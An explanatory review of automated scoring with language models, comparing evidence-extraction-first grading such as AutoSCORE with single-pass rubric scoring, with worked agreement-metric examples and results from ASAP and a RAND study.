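# Extracting evidence before scoring: two-stage and single-pass grading with language models

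## How a language model grades a written answer, in one step or two

Automated scoring is the use of software to mark written work, from one-sentence answers in a science test to full essays. Research on it goes back to Ellis Page's studies of essays in the 1960s (Higgins, Brew and colleagues, 2014, *Is getting the right answer just about choosing the right words?*). For most of the time since, developers built scoring programs by training statistical models on answers people had already marked. A large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to write replies to instructions, can score answers without being trained on marked ones. A teacher gives it the question, the marking rules and a student's answer, and it returns a score. Developers also use language models to grade the output of other language models.

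In single-pass scoring, a language model receives the marking rules and the answer in one call (one request and one reply) and returns a score, with or without written reasoning. In two-stage grading, the first step records evidence from the answer that bears on the marking rules, such as quotations, yes/no flags and counts, and a separate step turns that record into a score. Researchers disagree about whether the extra step is worth having, partly because they disagree about what a grader is for. Someone who wants marks close to a human's at the lowest price may choose differently from someone who has to explain a mark to a student.

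### Rubrics

A rubric is a set of written rules for what an answer must contain or show to earn each score. A criterion is a single requirement in the rubric that a grader can judge on its own. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, sorts rubrics by how finely they divide the judgement. A holistic rubric produces one overall score. An analytic rubric scores each dimension of quality separately. An atomic rubric divides the judgement into single propositions that a grader can answer only yes or no.

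*Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a study by Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND, uses holistic scores from PERSUADE, a collection of argumentative essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 12. Each essay has a single expert score from 1 to 6. ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by learners of English, uses an analytic rubric with separate scores for six traits, including cohesion, syntax and vocabulary. A holistic rubric is quicker to apply because it needs only one decision per essay, but an analytic rubric shows students how they scored on each trait.

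Many rubrics give a single holistic score but base it on which parts an answer contains. *AutoSCORE* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses one as its worked example, a rubric that scores a science investigation from 0 to 3. An answer earns 3 if it draws a valid conclusion and describes two ways to improve the experimental design or the validity of the results. It earns 2 for a valid conclusion with one improvement, or for two improvements without a valid conclusion. It earns 1 for only one of these elements, and 0 for little or no correct information. A human marker would probably check for each part before choosing a score, and two-stage grading makes a program do the same.

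### Four ways to arrange the work

Let X be the task, which includes the question, any source material and the rubric. Let R be the student's answer, Z the evidence record and y the score the grader returns. Most graders that researchers have built use one of four arrangements.

| Arrangement | What happens | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Direct scoring | One call returns the score | y = f(X, R) |
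| Evidence and score in one call | One call writes the evidence, then the score | (Z, y) = f(X, R) |
| Record-plus-answer scorer | An extractor writes the record; the scorer receives the record, the rubric and the answer | Z = e(X, R), then y = f(Z, X, R) |
| Record-only scorer | An extractor writes the record; the scorer receives the record and the rubric, but not the answer | Z = e(X, R), then y = g(Z, X) |

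An invented answer to the science question shows how the two methods differ. Suppose a class has measured how far a toy car rolls on three surfaces. One pupil correctly concludes that the car went furthest on tile, and adds that the class should have released it from the same height every time and repeated each run. Under the rubric, this answer should score a 3.

In direct scoring, the model gets one prompt containing the instruction, the rubric, the answer and the required format, and replies with a numeric score. It may add a paragraph of reasoning.

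When one call produces both the evidence and the score, the reply gives the relevant passages first and the score last. A language model generates each word based on the words before it, so the evidence can influence the score only if it comes first. *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models plan operations, uses a variant of this method. A single call covers the whole rubric and returns only the items that the text fails, each with quoted evidence and a rationale. Items not listed count as passes, and the score is the fraction of items passed, calculated from the list rather than generated by the model.

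With two stages, the extractor first fills in a form. For the science rubric, Wang and colleagues' form has one field each for the valid conclusion, design improvements and validity improvements. The form is in JSON, a plain-text format of labelled fields that other programs can process. The toy-car answer would yield something like valid conclusion, true; design improvements, one ("same height every time"); validity improvements, one ("repeated each run"). AutoSCORE then passes this record and the original answer to a second call, which makes it a record-plus-answer scorer.

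A record-only scorer grades from the form alone. The function g can be another call to a language model or a fixed rule. For this rubric, let c be 1 if the conclusion is valid and 0 if it is not, and let n be the number of improvements of either kind. Then the rule y = c + min(n, 2) reproduces all four levels of the rubric. Few rubrics reduce to such simple arithmetic, and *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) instead fits a formula to answers that people have already scored.

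The two kinds of scorer can give different scores when the extractor makes a mistake. If it misses the remark about repeating each run, n is 1 and the rule gives 2. A language model used in place of the rule couldn't correct the mistake either if it received only the record. Any two answers with the same record are the same input to a record-only scorer. A record-plus-answer scorer still has the pupil's sentence and may return the correct 3. But that 3 doesn't follow from the record, so a teacher who checks the record against the rubric will get 2 instead.

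Criteria decomposition is easy to confuse with evidence extraction, but it is a separate choice. It means splitting a rubric into smaller criteria, judging each one separately and combining the verdicts. The grader doesn't have to record a quotation. In the yes/no version that Malaquias Jr. (2026) describes in *Prosa*, each criterion is a function that maps a task and a response to 0 or 1, and the score can be the share of criteria that the response meets. Dev and colleagues test two decomposition methods, neither of which has a stage that extracts evidence. In their list-of-items method, the model judges one element of the rubric per call and returns 0 or 1, and the program adds up the results. In the method they call criteria decomposition, another model first converts the rubric into a tree of weighted subcriteria.

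Conversely, AutoSCORE extracts evidence under several headings and then assigns one overall score in a single judgement, without a verdict on each criterion. *MA-Bench* combines itemised verdicts with quoted evidence in one call. An experiment showing that decomposition helps or hurts is therefore only indirect evidence about extraction.

### Two measures of agreement

Researchers usually judge a grader by comparing its scores with human scores for the same answers. Two common measures are normalized mean absolute error and quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). We can compute both for two graders, A and B, using an invented set of ten answers, each with a human score from 0 to 2.

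| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Grader A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Grader B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Normalized mean absolute error is the average distance between the grader's score and the human score, divided by the length of the scale. Grader A is one point off on answers 3 and 7 and two points off on answer 10, for a total of four points over ten answers, or 0.4 per answer. The scale runs from 0 to 2, so the normalized error is 0.4 ÷ 2 = 0.20. Grader B is one point off on four answers, which also comes to 0.20. An error of zero means the grader matched the human score on every answer. Dividing by the length of the scale allows errors on a 0–2 question to be compared with errors on a 1–6 essay.

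QWK measures agreement after a correction for chance, and it penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), a synthesis of research on the subject, uses it as the primary index for those two reasons. The formula is

QWK = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

Each pair of scores i and j gets the weight (i − j)² ÷ (U − L)², where U and L are the top and bottom of the scale. On a 0–2 scale a one-point gap weighs 1/4 and a two-point gap weighs 1. Grader A has two one-point gaps and one two-point gap, so its observed disagreement is 1/4 + 1/4 + 1 = 1.5.

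The chance figure is the average disagreement expected if the grader gave the same numbers of 0s, 1s and 2s but assigned them to answers at random. The human and grader A each gave three 0s, four 1s and three 2s. By chance, the human would give a 0 and the grader a 1 in 3 × 4 ÷ 10 = 1.2 cases. Four combinations have a one-point gap (0 with 1, 1 with 0, 1 with 2, 2 with 1), which makes 4.8 cases with a total weight of 1.2. The two combinations with a two-point gap (0 with 2, 2 with 0) would occur in 0.9 cases each, with a total weight of 1.8. The expected disagreement is therefore 3.0, and grader A's QWK is 1 − 1.5 ÷ 3.0 = 0.50.

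Grader B gave the same numbers of 0s, 1s and 2s as grader A, so its expected disagreement is also 3.0. Its four one-point gaps have a total weight of 1.0, which gives a QWK of 0.67. Grader A matched the human exactly on seven answers and grader B on six, but B has the higher QWK because A gave a 0 to an answer worth 2. That two-point gap has a weight of 1, while B's two additional one-point gaps have a combined weight of 0.5.

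A grader that gave every answer a 1 would be off by one point on six answers, for a normalized error of 0.30, which is not far above 0.20. But its QWK would be 0, because its observed and chance disagreement are both 1.5, and its scores would not help tell which answers are better. A normalized error therefore means little without knowing the error a constant guess would get on the same answers.

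### The ASAP data and the trouble with human scores

Much of the research on these graders uses data from the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP), a pair of competitions that the Hewlett Foundation funded in the early 2010s. American state education departments supplied the student responses. The short-answer set has ten questions in science, biology and English language arts, scored on scales of 0–2 or 0–3. Grade 10 students answered nine of the questions, and grade 8 students answered the other. The training portion contains about 17,000 answers, and the average length ranges from 23 to 59 words by question. The essay set has eight prompts, each with 723 to 1,805 essays, and its scoring scales have from 4 to 61 levels. *A large-scale corpus for assessing source-based writing quality* (Crossley, Baffour and colleagues, 2025) introduces ASAP 2.0, a collection of about 25,000 argumentative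 essays that students based on source texts. The new collection includes the source texts and applies consistent rubrics, both of which the original lacked.

Two people scored each response in the original ASAP sets, so agreement between humans can be measured. On the short answers, Higgins and colleagues report that the QWK between the two raters ranges from 0.738 on one English question to 0.970 on another. They doubt that the two ratings were always independent, because agreement on some questions was well above what earlier studies of short answers had found.

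Essays produce more disagreement. In *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, Uto (2026) calculates an average QWK of 0.754 between the two human raters over the eight ASAP prompts, with a range of 0.629 to 0.851. Raters get tired, misread essays or are careless. The scores that researchers treat as correct contain those errors, so a grader that judged every essay perfectly would still disagree with some of the scores.

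The highest QWK a program could reach is above 0.754. Uto starts from classical test theory, which treats each rater's score as a true score plus random error. The reliability of a set of scores, ρ, is the share of their variance that comes from true differences between essays. If the errors are unrelated to the true scores, the correlation between the true scores and the recorded ones is √ρ. If a perfect grader's scores also have the same average and spread as the recorded ones, its QWK is about √ρ too.

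Benchmarks often use the average or sum of two raters' scores as the target. Because the raters' errors partly cancel, the target is less noisy than either rater's scores, and a program can agree with it better than the raters agree with each other. Uto estimates that, averaged over the eight prompts, a perfect grader would reach 0.926, the upper limit, and a grader as error-prone as one human rater would reach 0.805. A program that scores 0.77 against the averaged marks therefore exceeds the agreement between human raters but is still less accurate than one human rater. On the first essay prompt, the raters' agreement with each other is 0.721, while the grader with one human's error would reach 0.777 and the perfect grader 0.915. The 0.915 limit implies a reliability of about 0.84, so about 16% of the variance in the target scores is noise.

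Comparisons across papers need care even on the same essays, because the target score can differ. ASAP's final score is the sum of the two ratings for some prompts and the higher or lower of the two for others. Uto replaced it with an average or sum where it was neither. The estimated limits also assume that the raters' errors are independent. If both raters tend to overrate long essays, for example, averaging leaves that bias in the target, and a grader that judged every essay on its merits would fall short of the estimated limit.

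## The case for extracting evidence first

The argument for recording evidence before scoring is older than large language models. Test designers made a version of it in the early 2000s, and several earlier grading programs worked in that order. Current supporters add that a language model will grade more like a trained rater if it has to find the relevant parts of an answer before choosing a score.

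### Scores as conclusions from evidence

In evidence-centered design, a method of designing tests, a score is the conclusion of an argument. Mislevy and Riconscente (2005), in *Evidence-Centered Assessment Design*, explain the idea with a court case. A witness saw the defendant driving a red car shortly after the theft of a red car. The sighting supports the charge but doesn't prove it, because a friend may have lent the defendant a different red car. A teacher has a similar problem when inferring what a student knows from an answer a few sentences long. The inference requires relevant evidence and a rule connecting it to the conclusion.

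The method separates two kinds of rule. Evaluation procedures, such as answer keys and rubrics, turn a piece of work into recorded observations. A measurement model then sets how strongly each observation supports a claim about the student. The designer has to decide early what counts as evidence, because the same work can be evidence of different things. Mislevy and Riconscente give the example of an essay about a chemical process. The grader should look at whether the paragraphs follow logically if the test is of writing, and at whether the explanation is accurate if it is of chemistry.

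A testing program can separate the two jobs, which Almond, Steinberg and Mislevy (2001) call evidence identification and evidence accumulation in *A sample assessment using the four process framework*. They argue that a modular structure makes design more efficient and lets developers reuse parts. In grading, one benefit would be that the scoring rules can change without changing the evidence. A school that has recorded which facts each answer contains can raise the number needed for full marks and recalculate every score without rereading the answers.

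Two-stage grading follows the same principle but divides the work at a different point. In evidence-centered design, accumulation combines results from many tasks into an estimate of a student's ability. Both stages of a two-stage grader work on a single answer, so in Mislevy and Riconscente's terms the whole grader does evidence identification. Their framework gives a reason to decide in advance what counts as evidence and to record it, but it doesn't specify how a program carries out each process or require two separate steps for marking one answer.

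### Earlier graders that looked for evidence

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation, built a grader called *c-rater* that works this way. Leacock and Chodorow (2003) presented it, and Sukkarieh and Blackmore (2009) described a later version. Each question comes with a list of concepts that a good answer could contain. For example, one biology question asks for two ways the body maintains homeostasis, a stable internal state, during exercise. Its concepts are sweating, dilation of blood vessels and increased circulation. An answer with at least two concepts earns 2 points, an answer with one earns 1, and any other answer earns 0. The program first identifies which concepts are present and then applies the question's scoring guide, which makes it a record-only scorer with a fixed rule.

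Recognizing the concepts is the hard part. For the 2009 version, a person wrote model sentences for each concept and chose the essential words and their acceptable synonyms. One model sentence for sweating was "to release moisture", and "water" could replace "moisture". The program corrected the spelling of a student's answer, analysed its grammar and estimated the probability that each sentence expressed the concept. If the highest probability was at least 0.5, the concept counted as present. Matching words was not enough, as Sukkarieh and Blackmore show with "Peter was thrown by the ball", which got a probability of only 0.37 as a match for "Peter threw the ball".

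They also asked human raters to mark each concept as present, absent or negated, and to quote the words that justified marking it present or negated. In one answer to the homeostasis question, "releasing water" is the evidence for sweating and "increasing blood flow" is the evidence for increased circulation. The program's feedback listed the concepts the student got right, and Sukkarieh and Blackmore regard that list as a transparent justification for the score.

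Sukkarieh and Blackmore tested the program on 12 reading and mathematics questions that seventh and eighth graders in Maine had answered. On 11 of the 12, the program's average agreement with the two human raters was lower than the humans' agreement with each other. Agreement was measured with unweighted kappa, which corrects for chance but treats every disagreement as equally serious. Across the questions, kappa ranged from 0.71 to 1.00 between the humans, and the program's average kappa with them ranged from 0.55 to 0.94. Some of the program's errors came from wording that the model sentences didn't cover. Writing those sentences by hand was also slow, and Stoyanchev helped develop an automatic method that reached comparable accuracy. A large language model can recognize many paraphrases without a list of them, which makes the old design much easier to apply to a new question.

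Mizumoto, Ouchi and colleagues (2019), in *Analytic Score Prediction and Justification Identification in Automated Short Answer Scoring*, tested whether training a grader on marked evidence makes it more accurate. They collected 12,600 answers by Japanese high school students to six reading questions. Annotators scored each answer on every criterion and marked the words that earned the points. The researchers trained some neural networks on the scores alone and others on both the scores and the marked words. Each network scored the criteria separately, and the answer's total was the sum of those scores.

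Training on the marked words improved agreement with the human scores on every question. The improvement was larger when there were fewer examples to learn from. With 25 annotated answers per question, the average QWK for the criterion scores rose from 0.516 to 0.610, and with 200 it rose from 0.794 to 0.822. Mizumoto and colleagues also found that, on the question with the lowest performance, the network scored more accurately when it picked out the right words. QWK was 0.835 for answers where more than 70% of the words it picked were ones the annotators had marked, and 0.182 where fewer than half were. Unclear answers may explain part of that gap, since they are harder to score and their evidence is harder to find.

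These results support the idea that a grader benefits from focusing on the right words. They give weaker support for a separate extraction step, because a single network learned to find the words and score them at the same time. It also learned from evidence that people had marked, whereas a language-model extractor usually works from instructions.

Supporters of evidence extraction also point out that two answers can get the same score for different reasons. Hellman, Andrade and Habermehl (2023), in *Scalable and Explainable Automated Scoring for Open-Ended Constructed Response Math Word Problems*, built a grader at the education company Pearson to tell such answers apart. One of their examples asks how many slices there are in two large pizzas of 16 slices each and two small pizzas of 8 slices each. Students get one point for the answer, 48, one for showing 2 × 16 and 2 × 8, and one for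 showing 32 + 16. A student who writes only "48" gets 1 out of 3, and so does a student who writes the two multiplications and stops. The first student needs to show working, and the second needs to finish the problem.

Hellman and colleagues' program searches for the expressions that count as evidence for each point, awards or withholds the point, and adds up the total. It then generates an explanation from the evidence it found. The program can also look for evidence against a point. For example, if a question asks for 4 ÷ 2, a student who writes 4 − 2 gets the right number by the wrong method, and a rule can withhold the point.

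### AutoSCORE's objections to single-pass scoring

AutoSCORE applies the same order of work to large language models, although Wang and colleagues cite neither evidence-centered design nor any of these earlier graders. They find four faults in single-pass scoring:

- A model can give the same score as a human for different reasons, and an auditor can't trace what those reasons were.
- Without a step that checks the criteria one by one, nobody knows whether the model holds similar answers to the same standard.
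- When the rubric, the question and the answer are all in one prompt, the model may overlook some criteria and give others too much weight.
- Small changes in the wording or format of the prompt can change the score.

Wang and colleagues attribute all four faults to the lack of a step that identifies evidence for each criterion before scoring. They cite earlier research for each fault rather than measuring it themselves. For the worry about consistent standards, they cite a study of position bias, in which the order of the candidate answers affects which one a model chooses. A grader that marks one answer at a time against a rubric doesn't face that problem.

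AutoSCORE's design also doesn't avoid all of these conditions. Its extractor receives the rubric, the question and the answer together, just as a single-pass grader does. The form that the extractor has to fill in has a place for every part of the rubric, which may even out the coverage. AutoSCORE uses two prompts instead of one, and Wang and colleagues didn't test how sensitive it is to the wording of either.

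### From a rubric to a record

Wang and colleagues illustrate the method with a science question: "Which plastic is most stretchable and how could the experiment be improved?" The 0–3 rubric is the same as in the toy-car example. An answer with a valid conclusion earns 3 points if it includes two improvements and 2 points if it includes one.

Before any grading, Wang and colleagues turned each rubric into a template by hand. They define a component as a piece of text in the answer that reflects one of the rubric's rules, and the template can store it as a true/false value, a count or the text itself. The plastics template has six fields and uses all three forms. In the published version of the paper, they suggest that another model could write the templates in future.

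The student in the example concludes that "plastic sample B stretched the most" and guesses that it stretches easily. The student then proposes two changes, naming the type of plastic and "stating how much weight is put on each clamp". The extractor reads the task and the answer and fills in the template as follows.

| Field | Type | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| valid_conclusion | true or false | true |
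| conclusions | list of text | "plastic sample b stretched the most." |
| design_improvements | list of text | "indicate how much weight is put on each clamp." |
| validity_improvements | list of text | (empty) |
| design_count | whole number | 1 |
| validity_count | whole number | 0 |

The prompt requires the extractor to return the record as valid JSON. Wang and colleagues write that they chose a strict format because language models often fail to use evidence reliably when its format is loose or inconsistent. The format fixes the layout but not the wording of the evidence. The student wrote "stating how much weight", which the extractor paraphrased closely as "indicate how much weight".

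The scorer then assigns the score. Its instructions are to follow the rubric, settle ambiguities using the rubric's definitions and return only a whole number. Wang and colleagues also give the scorer the original answer so that it can check the record and correct errors. They describe two optional calls, one to verify the record and one to write feedback, but use only the extractor and the scorer in their experiments.

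The scorer gave the plastics answer a 2, which follows from the record of a valid conclusion and one improvement. But the student suggested two improvements, and the extractor recorded only the one about the weight. If naming the type of plastic is also a legitimate improvement, the answer deserves a 3. A strict marker might reject that suggestion as too vague, and Wang and colleagues don't give a human score for this answer. The record has no field for rejected suggestions, so a reader can't tell whether the extractor rejected this one or missed it.

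A defender of the method could still cite this example in its favour. A teacher who saw only the score of 2 would have to mark the answer again to find out what was wrong with it. With the record, the teacher can see that one of the two suggestions is missing and go straight to deciding whether it deserves credit.

The template's design affects which extraction mistakes can change the score. The plastics rubric gives the same credit for improvements to design and improvements to validity, so the score shouldn't change if the extractor puts a suggestion under the wrong heading. It could change if the extractor puts the suggestion under both, because it would be counted twice.

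### Why checkpoints might make a model more accurate

Wang and colleagues also argue that the extra step should improve the scores themselves. They picture grading as a path through a graph from the task to the score. A model that scores in one call can take many paths. A trained human rater, in their account, passes through particular checkpoints, such as finding the conclusion and then each improvement. The template makes the model pass through the same checkpoints. If this brings the model's path closer to the rater's, its scores should also be closer, and it should depend less on features that merely correlate with good answers.

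The AutoSCORE researchers give an example from an English question that asks how the author organizes an article on space junk. One student replied that the author organizes it in parts, starting with an introduction to pull the reader in and then changing the tone to show that he is serious. The human score was 1 out of 2. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave the answer a 0 when it scored directly. With AutoSCORE, the same model first recorded a method of organization and two supporting details, and then gave the answer a 1. The researchers selected this example, so it shows how extraction could prevent an oversight but not how often it does.

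Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the argument assumes human-like intermediate steps make the model's whole reasoning more human-like. Their comparison with human raters also simplifies what happens in practice. The professional raters in Mizumoto and colleagues' data had recorded only overall scores. Mizumoto and colleagues explain that scoring every criterion by hand is expensive, and that skilled raters can take the criteria into account implicitly. Good raters don't always write down the steps that AutoSCORE requires, though they may go through them mentally. AutoSCORE's scorer can also read the original answer, so it can reach a score without using the record.

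### How accurate AutoSCORE was

Wang and colleagues tested AutoSCORE on 6,656 answers from the ASAP competitions. Of these, 4,871 were grade 10 students' short answers to three questions, one each in science, biology and English. The other 1,785 were grade 8 students' responses to the first essay prompt. These essays averaged about 350 words and were scored from 1 to 6. The researchers used GPT-4o and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, also from 2024, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Each model graded the answers with AutoSCORE and, as a baseline, with a single prompt requesting a score under the official rubric.

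The table gives QWK for direct scoring, then QWK with AutoSCORE. The number of components is Wang and colleagues' count of the separate things each rubric requires.

| Answers | Components | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1 | 0.681 → 0.743 | 0.087 → 0.063 | 0.704 → 0.660 |
| Science | 3 | 0.701 → 0.717 | 0.150 → 0.261 | 0.533 → 0.504 |
| English | 4 | 0.540 → 0.629 | 0.354 → 0.447 | 0.422 → 0.490 |
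| Essays | 5 | 0.251 → 0.344 | 0.135 → 0.193 | 0.428 → 0.575 |

QWK rose in 9 of the 12 comparisons and fell in 3. GPT-4o improved on all four sets of answers. The 8-billion-parameter model got worse on biology, and the 70-billion-parameter model got worse on biology and science. Some changes are small, such as GPT-4o's gain of 0.016 on science, and Wang and colleagues report no margins of error to show which could be due to chance.

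The share of scores that exactly matched the human score also rose in 9 comparisons and fell in 3, but not in exactly the same ones. For example, exact matches fell from 81.9% to 80.6% with GPT-4o on biology, where QWK rose, and rose from 42.6% to 46.2% with the 70-billion-parameter model on science, where QWK fell. Only the 70-billion-parameter model on biology did worse on both measures, with exact matches down from 81.6% to 73.9%.

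Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to the complexity of the rubric. The biology rubric essentially requires counting key elements, and they suggest that a model can do this well enough without help, while errors by the extractor can still lower the score. Longer answers and rubrics with several parts give a model more to overlook. Averaged over the three models, the change in QWK rises with the number of rubric components, from −0.002 on biology to +0.033 on science, +0.083 on English and +0.099 on essays. This fits their explanation, but there are only four sets of answers, and they also differ in subject, length and scale, so the number of components may not be the cause.

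The suggestion that biology was already too easy to benefit doesn't fit every model. The 8-billion-parameter model had plenty of room to improve on biology, with a QWK of only 0.087, but still got worse. Even the best direct score on biology, 0.704, was below 0.738, the lowest agreement between human raters on any of the ASAP short-answer questions. Extraction errors are a more plausible explanation for these falls. Wang and colleagues compared samples of the biology and science records with human annotations, but they didn't trace the falls in QWK to particular errors.

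They also conclude that smaller models benefit more. On science, the 8-billion-parameter model's QWK rose by 74%, compared with 2.3% for GPT-4o. Those percentages depend heavily on the starting point, because even a small gain is a large percentage of a QWK of 0.150. In absolute terms, GPT-4o gained an average of 0.065 over the four sets, the 8-billion model 0.060 and the 70-billion model 0.036. On essays, the 8-billion model's QWK rose by 43% and GPT-4o's by 37%, but the absolute gains were 0.058 and 0.093.

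This matters for their advice that institutions with little computing power can use AutoSCORE with a small model instead of paying for a larger one. With AutoSCORE, the 8-billion-parameter model outperformed direct scoring by the 70-billion-parameter model on only one of the four sets, English (0.447 against 0.422). It didn't match direct scoring by GPT-4o on any of them. Two-stage grading also takes longer than direct scoring with the same model.

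Wang and colleagues write that GPT-4o's accuracy on essays rose by 26.9%, but their table shows that it fell from 0.280 to 0.269. Someone probably mistook the new accuracy, 26.9%, for the size of a gain. The sentence appears in both the September 2025 preprint and the version published at the AAAI conference in 2026. In the abstract, Wang and colleagues changed their claim that AutoSCORE "consistently improves" accuracy and agreement with human scores to "predominantly improves" for the published version. The new wording better describes the results table, which is the same in both versions.

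Wang and colleagues had not yet tried AutoSCORE in a classroom, and they tested mainly models that don't reason at length before replying. They note that models trained to do so, such as OpenAI's o1, might respond differently. Such a model may already look for each component on its own.

### Evidence first, without a second call

The baseline prompt requested a score directly, while AutoSCORE had the model write down evidence first and then assign the score in a second call. The experiment can't separate the effect of writing down evidence from the effect of the second call. To do that, Wang and colleagues would have needed a third grader that wrote down the same evidence and the score in one call.

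Xiong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement*, provide some evidence on the first difference. They based their scoring prompts on evidence-centered design, asking the model to identify features of the answer that match the rubric, map them to a score and explain the match. They used GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to score 1,500 narrative responses by students in grades 6 to 8. They compared each new prompt with an ordinary one in three forms: with no examples, with scored examples, and with an instruction to reason step by step.

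QWK was higher with the evidence-centered prompt in all nine comparisons. The best results came when prompts included examples. With those prompts, the evidence-centered version raised QWK from 0.700 to 0.814 in grade 6, from 0.691 to 0.845 in grade 7 and from 0.710 to 0.886 in grade 8. The ordinary prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning had the lowest QWK in every grade, between 0.500 and 0.547, so asking the model to reason was not enough to improve its scoring. Xiong and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps less when the model has no clear standard of evidence to reason towards.

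The prompts differed in more than the instruction to find evidence. The evidence-centered ones also explained what the score was meant to measure, described the writing task in more detail, and told the model to check whether copying, length, or errors in grammar and spelling could account for the evidence it found. Their examples included a written analysis of why each response earned its score, while the examples in the ordinary prompts gave only the score. Any of these differences could have produced part of the gain. All of the gain came from single-pass scoring, in which the model gave the evidence and the score in the same reply.

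## The case for scoring in one call

Xiong and colleagues improved scores without a second call by basing prompts on evidence-centered design. Supporters of single-pass scoring can therefore agree that evidence matters and still see no need for another stage. A stronger argument for scoring in one call is that dividing a judgement into parts can make the score worse.

### Judging the answer as a whole

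Under PERSUADE's holistic rubric, an essay earns a 6 for "clear and consistent mastery", which covers its point of view, evidence, organization, vocabulary and grammar together. It earns a 3 if it has one or more of several weaknesses, such as inadequate examples, lapses in coherence or an accumulation of errors. The rubric doesn't assign weights to these weaknesses, so the rater has to decide how much each one matters in a particular essay. Frequent grammatical errors might do little harm to a clear, well-supported argument but make a confused one impossible to follow. A grader that scores grammar separately and adds it to the rest takes off the same amount in both cases.

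Some qualities also have no passage that an extractor could quote. The "smooth progression of ideas" that the rubric requires for a 6 depends on the order of all the paragraphs. An extractor can record an opinion of the progression, but that opinion is already a judgement of the whole essay, and a scorer that sees only the extractor's record can't check it. That scorer also can't see anything the extractor left out, while a model that scores in a single call has the whole answer.

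Malaquias Jr. objects that holistic scoring makes a model combine many dimensions into one number, and that only a strong model can do this reliably. However, *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026), which evaluated open-weight models on several sets of essays, suggests that language models have substantial implicit knowledge of writing quality, particularly for holistic judgements. A model with that knowledge might not need separate instructions for each criterion.

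### RAND's comparison of five methods

The main evidence for the single call is the RAND study, which Dev and colleagues published in April 2026. They compared five ways of grading:

- **Single rubric.** This is single-pass scoring with the original rubric.
- **Metaprompting.** A model first rewrites the rubric, adding an expert persona, explicit decision rules and examples.
- **List of items.** The grader judges each required element in its own call.
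- **Criteria decomposition.** The grader scores a tree of weighted subcriteria.
- **DSPy optimization.** DSPy, a programming framework, searches for the wording of the prompt that gives the lowest error on a set of practice answers.

Dev and colleagues ran these methods with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, all from 2024 or early 2025. They used answers from four collections with human scores. The PERSUADE answers were 235 essays. The HarmBench answers were 596 replies by language models to harmful requests, each scored from 0 to 3 by adding up three people's verdicts on whether the model had complied. BioTAQ has 48 answers by a language model to questions about biology techniques. Each question has its own list of 1 to 22 items, and three doctoral-level biologists scored every answer. TwistDNA has records of language-model agents trying to order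 DNA from a supplier, which biologists scored from 0 to 6.

For criteria decomposition, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini turned each rubric into a tree. An optimization algorithm then adjusted the weights to minimize the error on 85 synthetic samples. To produce each sample, GPT-4.1 wrote an answer meant to deserve a particular score, and o4-mini graded it. The researchers kept the answer only if o4-mini's score matched the intended one and the answer wasn't too similar to existing ones. An expert then reviewed the labels.

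The table gives the normalized mean absolute error of the weighted tree and the single rubric, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Essays, tree | Essays, single rubric | HarmBench, tree | HarmBench, single rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.136 (0.124–0.149) | 0.134 (0.117–0.150) | 0.235 (0.219–0.252) | 0.098 (0.081–0.115) |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.142 (0.129–0.156) | 0.128 (0.111–0.144) | 0.218 (0.201–0.235) | 0.114 (0.097–0.132) |
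| GPT-4o | 0.155 (0.142–0.170) | 0.119 (0.104–0.135) | 0.196 (0.180–0.212) | 0.105 (0.088–0.124) |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.167 (0.153–0.183) | 0.129 (0.114–0.144) | 0.251 (0.235–0.270) | 0.146 (0.125–0.169) |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.180 (0.164–0.198) | 0.136 (0.119–0.154) | 0.387 (0.364–0.408) | 0.133 (0.114–0.154) |

The tree had the higher error in all ten comparisons. On HarmBench, the two methods' intervals don't overlap for any model. GPT-4.1 was off by about 0.3 points on the 0–3 scale with the single rubric and by about 0.7 with the tree. The differences on the essays were smaller. GPT-4.1 did almost equally well with both methods, while GPT-4o's error was 0.036 higher with the tree, or about 0.2 points on the 1–6 scale.

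Dev and colleagues used the list of items instead of the tree on BioTAQ and TwistDNA, whose rubrics name specific elements. On BioTAQ, the list helped the smaller models but not the larger ones.

| Model | BioTAQ, list of items | BioTAQ, single rubric |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.144 (0.096–0.201) | 0.120 (0.086–0.163) |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 (0.099–0.199) | 0.131 (0.086–0.191) |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.136 (0.096–0.175) | 0.152 (0.102–0.205) |
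| GPT-4o mini | 0.148 (0.100–0.209) | 0.175 (0.125–0.238) |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.155 (0.109–0.208) | 0.263 (0.207–0.323) |

Only Claude 3.5 Haiku's improvement is large, and even its two intervals overlap slightly. With 48 answers, the other differences could easily be due to chance. Dev and colleagues suggest that smaller models struggle to handle several criteria in one prompt, which would also explain Wang and colleagues' claim about AutoSCORE and small models. But on TwistDNA, all five models, including the three small ones, had a higher error with the list of items than with the single rubric.

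BioTAQ is still a good test of whether a capable model can weigh many criteria at once. Its official rubric is a checklist with one point per item, so the list of items matches the scoring rules exactly. GPT-4.1 got no measurable benefit from scoring the items one at a time.

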